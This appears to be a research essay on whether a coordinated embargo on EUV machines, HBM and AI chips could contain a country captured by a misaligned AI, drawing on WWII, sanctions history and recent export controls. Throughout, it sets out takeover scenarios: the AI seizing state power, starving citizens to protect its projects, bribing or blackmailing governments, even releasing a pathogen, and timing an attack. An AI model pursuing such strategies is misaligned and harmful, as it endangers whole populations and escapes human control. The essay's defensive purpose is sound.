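The synthetic plants' output of aviation fuel fell from 175,000 tons in April 1944 to 5,000 tons in September. Stocks were practically gone within six months of the first attacks. Early in 1945, according to the Survey, Soviet forces overran 1,200 German tanks that had no petrol. The bombers succeeded against oil because they destroyed nearly all of the supply and kept it from recovering, which they never managed with ball bearings.

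### Whether EUV machines and HBM are like any of these

None of the historical studies estimates *s* for chipmaking equipment or memory, so any comparison has to rest on how the goods work. The size of the loss also depends on which output is measured. If a country loses all its HBM, its production of the usual AI processors may stop, while its existing data centres keep running and its GDP hardly changes. An embargo could therefore cause only a small loss by the measures economists used for Germany and still end the growth of the AI's computing power.

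EUV machines differ most from the historical cases because a fab uses the same machine for years, whereas Germany's gas was used up when it was burned. If a tenth of a captured Taiwan's EUV machines failed each year, 59 percent would still be working after five years, giving engineers years to find substitutes. Older DUV machines can print some of the same patterns by exposing a layer several times, as Chinese fabs already do, but this takes longer and ruins more chips. For fabs that already have EUV machines, the embargo would therefore resemble the slow loss of a partly replaceable input, but it would immediately cut off the entire supply of EUV machines for new fabs.

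South Korea's solution would not work for EUV machines, since only one company in the world makes them. Germany's solution for ball bearings would not work either. The workers, designs and most of the machine tools at Schweinfurt survived, so Germany was restoring an existing industry, whereas most captured countries would have to build one from nothing. How long that would take depends heavily on how capable the AI is.

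HBM is more like oil, because factories use it up in making each product. A processor's design fixes how much HBM it needs, so for an existing design *s* is close to zero, and halving the supply of memory halves the number of processors. Three firms sell nearly all HBM, so if all three obeyed an embargo, the country would have almost no one else to buy from. Its stocks of HBM not yet built into processors would probably be small, since packaging plants use it soon after it arrives.

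Engineers could still redesign the processor to use ordinary memory, much as the Germans switched to plain bearings, but the new chip would be slower at many AI tasks. If it did 40 percent as much useful work as the old one, losing all HBM would stop the country from adding any new compute until the redesigned chip was in production, and would reduce new compute by 60 percent after that. If the redesign took two years, the delay would be serious for an AI in a race with outside states, even though the long-run loss was bearable.

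Ding and Dafoe offer a broader test of which goods deserve this kind of attention. They define how strategic an asset is as

importance × externality × nationalization

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on others rather than on the companies making a decision. Nationalization here means how far that cost or benefit falls on one country and not on its rivals. Because the three factors multiply, an asset that scores zero on any of them is not strategic. Machine guns are very important to an army, but they score low on externality because almost any country can make or buy them.

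Ding and Dafoe's theory describes three kinds of strategic asset, one of which leaves a country open to a cutoff because it has few substitutes and few suppliers. Their examples include computer chips since 1980 and nitrates during the First World War, when Chile produced almost 80 percent of the world's supply and the British navy kept it from reaching German explosives factories. Germany might have lost much earlier if its chemists had not learned to make nitrogen compounds from air. This example suggests that an asset can stop being strategic. Ding and Dafoe stress that being strategic is not a property of the good itself, a view they share with Olson.

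Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) are highly important inputs with few suppliers. There is also an externality, because a chipmaker saves money by keeping few spares and has no reason to consider the losses a cutoff would cause the whole country. An AI that took over the government would take those losses into account.

The third factor, how one-sided the harm is, varies most between captured countries. If outside states stopped selling HBM to a captured Netherlands, they would lose a small customer. A captured United States could respond by withholding the deposition tools and spare parts that Asian fabs need, so both sides would lose output. Ding and Dafoe would call that harm less rivalrous. An embargo meant to weaken a captured country relative to other states works only to the extent that the harm is one-sided.

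### How much a captured government could take from its people

National output is the wrong measure if the government cares only about part of it. Suppose the AI's own projects use a tenth of a country's electricity and an embargo removes half the supply. The government could keep those projects at full power by supplying them first, which would leave everyone else with 44 percent of the electricity they had before. The projects would start to lose power only once the supply had fallen by more than 90 percent.

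Wartime Germany diverted nitrogen, which both explosives and fertiliser require, from farms to munitions factories. Farms received 54 percent of the supply in the 1943–44 season. As bombing reduced production, the government planned to cut their share to 25 percent the following year and then to zero. This kept munitions factories supplied until about the end of 1944. After that, there was no nitrogen left to take from farmers, and workers began filling shells with a mixture of explosive and rock salt.

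*War of attrition* (Harrison and Voth, 2025) describes the civilian economy as Germany's shock absorber. It cites a British comparison of 21 heavily bombed towns with 14 that were largely untouched. Total output in the bombed towns fell 13.7 percent short of the others, but war production fell only 6 percent short, because officials passed much of the damage on to civilians.

Even so, the Nazi government limited cuts to civilian consumption because its leaders remembered the hunger, strikes and revolution of 1918 and feared that more hardship would break morale. By 1943 civilian consumption was only about 20 percent below its 1939 peak. The regime even increased production of furniture and textiles to supply families who had lost their homes.

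A captured government that didn't care about living standards could go much further. Supplying a mass army in the twentieth century took between one third and two thirds of a country's resources, according to *Economic Warfare in Twentieth-Century History and Strategy* (2020). The governments that did this still needed public support, or at least feared losing it. An AI with reliable control of the police and army might leave people only what they needed to keep working, and once robots could do the work, it might not leave them even that. An AI could therefore probably protect its own projects from a shortage of fuel, food or ordinary manufactured goods for longer than the historical cases suggest.

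While the AI still depended on human workers, hunger would limit output, because chipmaking needs very good technicians and exhausted people do the job poorly. By the end of 1944, Germans doing normal work had lost up to 15 percent of the calories in their rations and almost a quarter of the protein. A secret report from 1943 had already described severe fatigue among office workers, and in Bavarian towns the death rate rose by more than half between 1943 and 1944.

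Diversion also works only for resources that the rest of the economy has. A government can divert electricity, diesel, lorries and engineers, but nobody outside the chip industry owns an EUV machine, and nearly all HBM already goes into AI processors and similar chips. Phones and games consoles contain ordinary memory, so seizing them would not provide any HBM.

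## Whether outside states could agree on an embargo and enforce it

An embargo on a captured country would have to be nearly complete, because any supplier that didn't join could sell the country the small amount it needed most. Governments have achieved this with EUV machines, which only one company makes. They have been much less successful with chips. After the United States restricted sales of chipmaking tools to China, its allies took almost a year to introduce their own rules, which still leave large gaps. Those restrictions targeted an ordinary rival state, but a captured country would threaten every government asked to join, which might make agreement easier.

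### Why the last tenth of supply matters most

A supplier's power over a buyer rises steeply as its share of the supply approaches 100 percent. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World*, compare a state that controls 95 percent of an input with one that controls 85 percent. The first state's target has almost nowhere else to buy, while the second's can buy enough elsewhere to resist many demands. A rival supplier therefore does most of its damage to the dominant state's power as it grows from 1 to 10 percent of the market.

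Clayton and colleagues' main example is finance, where the United States and its allies provide 80 to 90 percent of financial services in many countries. After Russia invaded Crimea in 2014, it developed its own payment system and connected to Chinese ones. These could not replace the Western system, but Clayton and colleagues think they help explain why the financial sanctions imposed after 2022 had a somewhat muted effect.

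The earlier formula for lost output produces a similar curve. Suppose a captured country normally buys a fifth of the world's supply of an input that makes up 1 percent of its costs and is hard to replace (*s* = 0.1). If a coalition withholds a share *c* of world supply and the remaining sellers cannot expand production, the country can get at most (1 − *c*)/0.2 of its usual amount, by outbidding every other buyer. The table uses this maximum.

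| World supply withheld | Usual amount still available | Output lost | Value of one more unit, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 100% | 0% | The same |
| 85% | 75% | 1% | 16 times |
| 90% | 50% | 18% | About 140 times |
| 95% | 25% | 58% | About 170 times |
| 99% | 5% | 92% | About 170 times |

In this example, an embargo covering 80 percent of world supply has no effect. Raising coverage from 85 to 95 percent increases the country's loss from 1 to 58 percent of its supply. These losses overstate the harm to the AI, which would supply its own projects first. If those projects normally used a tenth of the country's supply, they would lose nothing at 95 percent coverage and half of what they needed at 99 percent.

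The last column shows why high coverage is hard to maintain. As more sellers refuse, the country will pay more to those still willing to sell. A government outside the coalition, or a company inside it willing to break the law, could make a fortune from a few shipments.

An embargo also has to cover more of the world's supply to work against a small country. A country that normally buys 2 percent of that supply could get everything it needs if the embargo missed 2 percent. The United States takes 78 percent of new AI compute, so an embargo that missed 10 percent would leave a captured United States with only about an eighth of its usual amount.

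For some goods, very few governments would have to agree. The Netherlands alone can withhold new EUV lithography machines, and South Korea and the United States are home to the three companies that sell nearly all high-bandwidth memory. An oil embargo would need either the cooperation of dozens of exporting countries or a naval blockade.

### How three allies aligned their controls

The controls on selling chipmaking tools to China are the closest precedent for such a coalition. On 7 October 2022, the United States restricted Chinese access to advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. The rules identified 11 types of tool that had no foreign substitute, according to *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, from the American think tank CSIS. The United States acted before its allies because Chinese companies were already buying tools as fast as they could,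 and because it wanted to show that it would bear the same costs it was asking of others. But the policy could not work for long without Dutch and Japanese cooperation.

The American, Japanese and Dutch governments reached an understanding in January 2023 but did not publish it. Japan's rules took effect that July and the Dutch rules in September, but ASML could still ship some of the newly restricted machines under existing licences until the end of the year, almost 15 months after the first American rules. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 8 percent in the first quarter of 2023 to 46 percent in the third, partly because ASML was catching up on old orders. An AI that expected an embargo could use a similar delay to buy much of what it would later need.

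The chip rules also had gaps. *Explaining all the US semiconductor export controls*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how Nvidia responded to the 2022 limits with the H800. It was very similar to the H100 but exchanged data with other chips more slowly, which made it legal to sell to China. The US tightened the rules in October 2023 and again in December 2024, when it added high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to the controls.

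ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). But the Dutch rules of 2023 restricted only some DUV machines, and China has continued to buy others in large numbers. Dutch and Japanese companies are also still allowed to service machines in China's advanced fabs, while American companies are not. In a statement from the Office of Senator Kim, another American senator complains that this arrangement "puts American companies last".

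The United States has not substantially updated its chip and tool controls since December 2024, according to ChinaTalk. Congress is trying to close the remaining gaps with the U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026), introduced in April 2026. The bill would direct American officials to ask allies to impose countrywide controls on certain tools and to refuse licences for servicing tools in listed Chinese facilities. Allies would have 150 days to comply. After that, the United States would apply its own controls to their companies, on the grounds that their machines rely on American technology.

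The MATCH Act, a US bill to curb ASML's sales, has passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and a further vote was approaching in late November (The Hague Insider, *Netherlands draws red line over US MATCH Act*, 2026). The Dutch foreign ministry had already called such measures "unacceptable between partners". The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, then told parliament that the country "will not be dictated to" (Quell, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*, 2026). In early December, the Dutch parliament wrote to Congress, arguing that the bill could undermine the technological lead it was meant to protect (The Hague Insider, *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act*, 2026).

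Part of the resistance is financial. The MATCH Act puts up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* reports that China provided 27 percent of ASML's revenue in 2025, compared with about 16 percent from the United States. It adds that the Netherlands and Japan could not adopt new controls on DUV machines without extensive work by their legislatures.

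Allies have forced Washington to back down before. In 1982, the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe. European governments told their companies to resume work, and Washington withdrew the order a few months later. ChinaTalk expects a milder reaction to the MATCH Act because it mainly threatens particular companies, whereas European leaders considered the pipeline vital to their energy security.

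A coalition that depends on one leading member can also weaken when an election changes that member's policy. In January 2025, the Biden administration announced limits on sales of AI chips to most of the world, but the Trump administration withdrew them in May. In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200 chips to China, and a January 2026 rule allowed officials to approve sales case by case, according to IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026).

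Governments can agree much faster after a shock. When Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, the United States announced controls on chips and other technology the same day. More than 30 countries, including all the main chipmaking countries except China, adopted similar rules within weeks. Governments might therefore embargo a captured country within days if it had attacked someone, but negotiate for months if it seemed peaceful.

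### How much gets through

Smuggled chips make up about 3 percent of the world's AI compute but about a third of China's, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Diverting a small share of the world's supply can thus meet a large part of one country's needs. Estimated smuggling tripled from the equivalent of 159,000 H100s in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025.

These figures are uncertain because much smuggling goes undetected. Publicly reported allegations alone add up to nearly 300,000 H100 equivalents, though courts have not yet ruled on most of them and some of the chips may never have reached China. A ChinaTalk analyst had earlier estimated 452,000, well within Epoch AI's range. At the top of that range, smuggled chips would provide most of China's AI compute.

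On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a US Senate committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." Nvidia had long denied this, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Huang said he learned in 2024 of a US investigation into whether Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer, was diverting chips to China. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

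Mollman (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* that Huang maintained Nvidia had complied with the export rules but said it could not control how its chips moved through the supply chain. If so, a manufacturer's compliance is not enough to enforce an embargo. Clayton and colleagues used language models to analyse companies' earnings calls and found that Western companies largely reported complying with American demands to sell less of certain technologies to China. Those reports cover what the companies themselves sell, but later owners may resell the goods.

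Large suppliers that stay outside a coalition can weaken its export controls, as Russia's imports show. *Challenges of Export Controls Enforcement* (Bilousova and colleagues, 2024) examined a group of goods that Russia needs for its weapons, including many kinds of chip. Russia imported $8.8 billion of them in the first ten months of 2023, only 10 percent less than before the controls. China and Hong Kong became the main sellers, and many of the parts came from Western manufacturers. However, researchers at the Bank of Finland found that the prices China charged Russia for export-controlled goods rose by 87 percent between 2021 and 2024, compared with 9 percent for other customers.

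Most of the chips in Russian weapons are ordinary ones that thousands of distributors stock, so the Russian case is weak evidence about EUV machines. An EUV machine needs specialists to install it, and ASML knows where it delivered each one. China bought most of its DUV machines legally. The main weakness in controls on large tools has been the sales that governments chose to allow, and a coalition could correct that by changing its rules. Spare parts are harder to control because they are small and often copied.

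A leaky embargo may still be worthwhile. *Indirect Geoeconomic Influence* (2026) recounts the political scientist David Baldwin's argument that sanctions should be compared with what would have happened without them, since full compliance almost never occurs. Without any controls, Chinese companies would not have needed smugglers and could have bought as many of Nvidia's best chips as they could afford.

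### What the record of sanctions measures

Sanctions usually fail to change a government's policy. The 2007 edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, by Gary Hufbauer and three co-authors, judged 34 percent of about 200 attempts since the First World War successful, meaning that the target did at least part of what the sanctioning states wanted and the sanctions contributed to that result. The rate was 51 percent for modest demands but 31 percent when the aim was to weaken the target's military.

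In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), the political scientist Robert Pape re-examined the 40 successes that an earlier edition of the Hufbauer team's study had found among 115 cases. He accepted only five, which is less than 5 percent of the 115. He concluded that military force had decided the outcome in 18 of the others. In eight, the target had not given in, six were not really cases of economic sanctions, and three were impossible to judge. Much of the disagreement is about definitions, because Pape wanted to know whether sanctions could replace force, while Hufbauer's team also gave sanctions credit for supporting it.

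The Global Sanctions Data Base, which Felbermayr and colleagues introduced in 2020, covers many more cases. Its first version had 729 from 1950 to 2016, and later versions have added hundreds more. Felbermayr and colleagues found that the success rate of sanctions rose until 1995 and then fell. The database relies heavily on official statements to judge success, and governments have reason to speak well of their own policies.

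All these studies may also miss some of the strongest cases. As Clayton and colleagues point out, a target that gives in to a threat never experiences the sanctions. Governments therefore tend to impose sanctions on targets that have already decided to resist.

A more basic problem is that most of these sanctions were meant to change leaders' minds, which works only if the harm reaches people the leaders care about or fear, and if giving in seems better to them than holding out. A misaligned AI might not care if its citizens were poor, and it would have little reason to surrender if it expected other governments to shut it down. An embargo meant to make a captured country give in would probably do worse than the historical average.

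An embargo meant to keep equipment out of a country can succeed even if the government never gives in, because the country can't use EUV machines it can't get. Its success depends on how many machines, chips or parts still arrive, which the usual success rates do not measure. But the embargo has to last as long as the danger does. The coalition could not lift it in exchange for promises, because it would have no reason to trust them.

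An embargo can help weaken a country's capabilities without changing its government's decisions, as happened in Iraq. The United Nations imposed an almost complete trade embargo in August 1990, after Iraq invaded Kuwait, and warships enforced it at sea. It did not persuade Iraq to leave Kuwait, and Saddam Hussein stayed in power until the American-led invasion of 2003. But the team that searched the country afterwards found that Iraq had ended its nuclear weapons programme in 1991 and had steadily lost the ability to restart it. Inspections and bombing also contributed to this. The embargo also caused severe hardship among ordinary Iraqis.

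From 1949 to 1994, the United States and its allies coordinated limits on exports to communist countries through a committee called CoCom. The limits covered semiconductors as well as weapons. Members often argued about what to restrict, and some companies cheated. In the early 1980s, for example, Japan's Toshiba Machine and Norway's Kongsberg supplied the Soviet Union with equipment that could make quieter submarine propellers. Even so, the arrangement lasted 45 years, probably because its members feared the same enemy.

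### What would be different about a captured country

A misaligned AI with an army would endanger every other state, including rivals. The Netherlands now weighs $9 billion in ASML sales against an American worry about China. Those sales would matter much less if the Dutch government believed that a captured country might eventually disarm the Netherlands or kill its people. China and the United States might even cooperate against a captured third country. The embargo would then avoid the gap that has helped Russia most, which is China's refusal to join the sanctions.

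Governments that share a danger would still be tempted to sell to the captured country. Each would receive all the profit from its own exports but suffer only part of the resulting harm, and it might expect the embargo to work despite its sales. The temptation would be greatest for governments that doubted the AI was in control. Suppose an embargo needs five governments, and each has an 80 percent chance of accepting the evidence that the AI is in control. If they decide independently, there is only about a one-in-three chance that all five will join. In practice they would share intelligence, which would make them more likely to agree but also more likely to make the same mistake.

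Lost trade would be a much larger obstacle if the captured country were the United States. It takes most of the world's new AI compute, so an embargo would cost TSMC and SK Hynix most of their AI business until buyers elsewhere had built enough data centres. The captured government could also offer bribes or threaten retaliation.

The coalition would also lose its usual organiser, the United States. American officials wrote the first chip controls, pressed allies to match them and claimed the right to punish foreign companies that did not comply. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger write in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* that American power also depends heavily on financial services. The United States can shut a foreign bank out of the dollar system for helping a sanctioned country, and no other government has a comparable tool. If an AI captured the United States, the outside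 states would not have that tool, and the AI could use it against them. The Dutch response to the MATCH Act suggests that allies would not automatically obey a captured American government, but refusing an American demand is far easier than organising an embargo on the United States.

An embargo would be easiest to organise against a captured China, because the export controls, the lists of restricted goods and the officials who enforce them already exist. The coalition would mainly have to extend the controls to deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines, parts and servicing.

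A captured Netherlands would be economically vulnerable to an embargo, but European Union rules would make one harder to impose. Goods move between EU countries without routine customs checks, so its neighbours would have to reintroduce them. EU sanctions also need unanimous approval, so the captured government could veto them, although other members could still impose their own national controls.

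### A treaty that would prepare the rules in advance

A treaty could settle much of this before any country was captured. In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI, published a draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit AI training and track every AI chip from the factory to a monitored data centre.

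The draft treaty sets a "presumption of denial" for selling non-members AI chips or the equipment to make them, which is slightly weaker than a ban because officials could still approve exceptions. Sales to non-members of other advanced chips, or the tools to make them, would require authorisation and tracking. Non-members could still rent monitored AI chips in member countries, but Scher and colleagues suggest the coalition could stop this if necessary.

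Member countries could normally buy AI chips from one another, which would give countries a reason to join. The rules for chipmaking equipment would be stricter, because a country might join, build up its fabs and then leave. An executive council, with the United States and China as its first members, would have to approve every transfer of this equipment, even between member countries.

If an AI captured a country outside the treaty, the coalition would already have a list of goods, a tracking system and a body to make decisions, so it could avoid most of the delay that followed the American rules of 2022. However, Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

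The draft treaty would work much less well if the AI captured the United States or China. The captured country would still be a member, so sales of AI chips to it would normally go ahead. The other founding member could veto sales of chipmaking equipment to it, but the captured country could also veto sales to others, for example by blocking new ASML machines for Taiwan or South Korea. The draft allows protective action against a member that persistently breaks the rules, but the outside states would first have to conclude that one of the treaty's two leading countries no longer controlled its own government.

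## How a captured country could answer an embargo

The fourth premise requires outside states to act together and maintain the embargo, and a captured country would try to make that painful. It could stop its own exports, offer individual governments something they valued more than the embargo, or attack a supplier. Whether the embargo lasted would depend on which side could better withstand the loss of trade and on whether the AI was willing to wait.

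### Asymmetric dependence

Hirschman used Bulgaria as one example of how trade can be a source of power. In 1938 Germany accounted for more than half of Bulgaria's foreign trade, while Bulgaria accounted for little more than 1 percent of Germany's. If trade between them had stopped, Bulgaria would have had to find new customers for most of its exports, while Germany would have been little affected. Under such asymmetric dependence, both sides lose if trade stops, but one can bear the loss better and can therefore make demands of the other.

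In *Power and Interdependence* (1977), Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye distinguished sensitivity from vulnerability. A country is sensitive to a cutoff if it suffers before it has had time to adapt, and vulnerable if it would still suffer after adapting. In their example, two countries each import 35 percent of their oil. A price rise would hurt both at first, but if one could switch to its own wells at moderate cost, only the other would remain vulnerable. By the same reasoning, a captured country could do only brief harm by withholding goods that outside states could replace within a year.

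Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized interdependence*, extended the argument from pairs of countries to whole networks. Money, data and parts often pass through a few central hubs, and a state with authority over a hub can use it to coerce others, which they call weaponized interdependence. The state can cut an adversary off (the chokepoint effect) or monitor what passes through (the panopticon effect), provided its own laws and institutions allow it. They found that the United States and its allies could do both with the messages banks use to arrange transfers. On the internet, the United States could monitor traffic but lacked the institutions to demand that other states be cut off. An AI that had captured the US government could ignore such legal limits, so it might have more ways to retaliate than an elected government.

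Keohane and Nye doubted that one country would stay dominant, because networks have several hubs and new connections form over time. Farrell and Newman think such imbalances last. Fishman argues in Foreign Affairs that a state needs a near-monopoly to control a chokepoint, such as China's roughly 90 percent share of the world's rare-earth refining. Even a near-monopoly might not last through a long embargo, because outside states and the captured country would both be building substitutes.

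### Rare earths against chips

A trade dispute between China and the United States offers the best recent evidence on retaliation. In April 2025, after new American tariffs, China began to require a licence for each export of seven rare earths, including two used in strong magnets. *How to Break China's Minerals Chokehold* (Freymann, 2025) reports that within weeks, buyers in North America, Europe and East Asia were scrambling for supplies and a handful of factories were talking about cutting production.

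In late May the United States stopped sales of chip design software to China, partly in retaliation, as Liu reported for CNN in *US lifts chip design software curbs against China following London trade talks*. It also restricted exports of ethane, a raw material for plastics. It lifted both restrictions in early July as China made concessions on rare earths, according to the Oman Observer's *US lifts curbs for chip design software due to trade war truce* (2025).

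The dispute soon resumed. On 29 September, the United States introduced its Affiliates Rule, which extended export restrictions on listed companies to any firm they owned at least half of. On 9 October, China announced controls on five more rare earths and some equipment for processing them. The new rules also covered products that foreign factories made with Chinese rare earths, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). The United States had long used the same method to control chips made abroad.

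Presidents Trump and Xi agreed a truce in South Korea at the end of October. China postponed its October controls for a year, and in return the United States suspended the Affiliates Rule for the same period, according to *United States and China Negotiate One Year Trade Deal*, a note by the law firm Wiley. The White House also said that China would issue general licences for rare earths, gallium and germanium, and described this as effectively removing the April controls (Fortune, 2025).

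Global Rift reports that exporters still needed a separate licence for each sale in December 2026. China's rare-earth shipments were also still far below their level before the dispute, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese foreign ministry official, told Reuters that Beijing had learned to keep its promises step by step instead of all at once. A captured government could ration its exports in the same way, so that its customers would always have further supplies to lose.

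The truce has continued through short extensions. On 9 November 2026, China extended the pause on its October controls by two months, to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). A separate suspension of limits on mineral sales to the United States now runs until 27 January, according to Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026). A new American rule on advanced AI chips took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

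China's retaliation therefore had a real but limited effect. American officials lifted the software restrictions after about five weeks and suspended the Affiliates Rule after six. They kept the ban on EUV machines and most of the other limits on chipmaking tools, which would matter far more to an AI. The two governments were also arguing about tariffs and market access. Governments that feared for their survival would probably accept idle car factories for much longer.

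An AI that captured China could stop these exports completely rather than just slow them through licensing. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* argues that China's hold on raw materials, magnets and batteries would let it disrupt production of robots and self-driving vehicles in the United States and allied countries. This would do less immediate harm to their existing data centres, so they could keep their lead in compute while falling behind in robots.

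### What a captured United States could withhold

A captured United States could stop selling chip design software, but the 2025 restrictions were too brief to show how well foreign designers could manage with the copies they already had. Withholding spare parts for American chipmaking tools would do more harm, because Asian fabs have no quick substitute for many of them. The AI could also close foreign customers' cloud accounts immediately. Any American-owned servers that other governments seized would be useful only if the AI had not locked or damaged them first.

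The United States has already shown how quickly it can withdraw access to AI models. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreigner access to its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled the models for everyone. Customers who used them through large cloud platforms lost access at the same time. International access to Fable, the more widely used model, returned on 1 July.

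*Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) uses this case to examine the risks for countries that depend on foreign AI. All 50 top-ranked models come from the United States or China. Building national data centres often does not end the dependence. About 70 percent of the national AI projects in one index have a foreign partner, and four fifths of those partners are American.

Countries without their own leading models could fall back on open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights so that anyone with enough chips can run them. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that equipping a country to run such models for sensitive government work would cost tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. They recommend keeping copies of the weights, because a government could later block the websites that distribute them.

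Open-weight models may be weakest in cybersecurity, where outside states would need them most. In July 2026, British and American government evaluators tested Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest American models did so six or seven times. The evaluators had switched off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not have had the same abilities. Still, the results suggest that states relying on open-weight models could have trouble defending their networks against a captured AI.

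Outside states would have to consider giving up the captured country's AI services even if the AI kept offering them, because an AI that wrote software for foreign banks or managed foreign hospitals could spy on or sabotage them. The AI might gain more by keeping its services cheap and available than by withdrawing them, since governments that cut them off would face complaints from their own citizens. If an AI captured China, governments would also have reason to distrust future Chinese open-weight models.

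Countries could prepare for such a cutoff, as they did with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe and China built their own systems and Russia revived an old one, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. Woodward and Rogoyski think the June order gives countries a similar reason to seek alternatives to American AI. Each alternative they built before an AI captured the United States would reduce what that AI could threaten to cut off.

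### Offers to governments that break ranks

A captured country could get around an embargo by persuading one government in the coalition, rather than all of them, to let a few shipments through. In return, it could offer that government a cure for a common disease, better weapons or protection from a neighbour. Shulman told Patel that an escaped AI's knowledge might be worth as much as the planet. He suggested that the AI could overcome distrust by starting with benefits that the other side could check immediately.

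The AI could combine offers with threats. In one of Shulman's examples, it releases a pathogen after developing a countermeasure, and protects only those who surrender. It could also threaten to kill individual leaders. An offer of medicine might therefore be hard to tell from blackmail, and a government that accepted might only be trying to save its people.

A captured country would have reason to sell services and finished doses of a drug instead of the drug's formula. A government that had the formula could make the drug itself and rejoin the embargo. If it depended on monthly deliveries, the AI could stop them whenever the government disobeyed. This would give the AI the kind of power that Hirschman described, even over countries that had previously traded little with the captured country.

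Access to AI technology already influences alliances. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the United Arab Emirates accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China in exchange for a framework to build a five-gigawatt AI campus. An AI that controlled the United States could offer similar deals on much better terms. Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands supply essential parts of the chip industry and rely on American military protection, which the AI could offer to maintain or threaten to withdraw.

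A captured Netherlands would have much less to offer, since the outside states would have nearly all the world's chips and probably better AI systems. Those states could share their own medicines and technology with any government that kept to the embargo. They would have to make that offer early, because a government that joined the embargo and got nothing in return would be the easiest to tempt away.

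The captured country's offers to other governments would be more likely to weaken an embargo on chips than one on EUV machines. Almost any government could pass on chips it had bought legally, but very few have firms that can service the machines.

### Japan's decision in 1941

Japan, which faced an oil embargo in 1941, is the best-known example of a country that went to war instead of giving in. On 26 July, President Roosevelt froze Japanese assets after Japan moved troops into southern Indochina. Britain and the Netherlands took similar steps. American officials then refused to release the money Japan needed to buy oil, which turned the freeze into an embargo. The United States had supplied about four fifths of Japan's oil.

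Japan had roughly 50 million barrels of oil in storage. At the end of July, Admiral Osami Nagano, chief of the navy staff, told the emperor that this would last two years, or 18 months if Japan went to war. In October he warned other leaders that the navy was burning 400 tonnes an hour, or about 3.5 million tonnes a year. American negotiators also wanted Japan to leave China, where it had been fighting since 1937.

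Japan's leaders saw their stocks as a limit on how long they could delay, because a fleet nearly out of fuel could not fight for new supplies. In September they agreed to decide on war if diplomacy showed no sign of success by early October. On 7 December, when less than a fifth of the two years had passed, they attacked Pearl Harbor and set out to conquer the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies.

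The seizure worked at first. Allied crews had destroyed many wells and refineries, but Japanese engineers got the fields producing again. American submarines then sank so many tankers that almost no oil was reaching Japan by 1945.

The danger of war with a captured country could likewise peak long before its supplies ran out. The earlier formula for the length of a shortage doesn't account for this, because it assumes the country waits until its endurance time is over.

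### Whether a successful embargo would provoke an attack

An embargo that works makes waiting less attractive. Suppose an AI has a chance *p*₀ of winning a war now and a smaller chance *p*₁ of winning one in three years. If it waits, it also has a chance *q* of escaping the embargo in the meantime, either by making its own supplies or because the coalition collapses. If escape is worth as much to it as victory, waiting is better when

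*q* + (1 − *q*) × *p*₁ > *p*₀

With *p*₀ at 30 percent and *p*₁ at 10 percent, the AI should wait only if its chance of escape is above about 22 percent. A tighter embargo lowers that chance and so strengthens the case for attacking early. Outside states could reduce the danger by improving their defences before the embargo began. If this lowered *p*₀ to 10 percent, the same as *p*₁, the AI would lose nothing by waiting.

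The captured country's relative position could decline as fast as Japan's did, even though its chips would not run out as Japan's oil did. In the earlier example, its compute relative to outside states fell by more than half in the first year. An AI that relied on its compute to win a war would have a strong reason to fight during that year, while one that expected its software to improve faster than its opponents' would have less reason to hurry.

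An embargo would also remove one of the AI's reasons for restraint. Farrell and Newman describe Nye's argument that states with closely linked economies are less likely to launch cyberattacks that would also hurt themselves. While the AI bought Dutch machines and Japanese chemicals, bombing the factories that made them would harm its own industry. Once the sales stopped, it would have less to lose by attacking. The political scientist Dale Copeland similarly argues that dependence on trade encourages peace only while a state expects the trade to continue.

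The threat of retaliation might not restrain a country captured by AI. Shulman thinks the prospect of mutual destruction may deter an AI less than it deters people, because the AI may not care whether particular copies of it survive. It would still need some copies to survive, and a way to rebuild industry. An AI that still depended on human workers and foreign parts could not count on being able to rebuild, so the threat would probably work better in the early years of an embargo than later.

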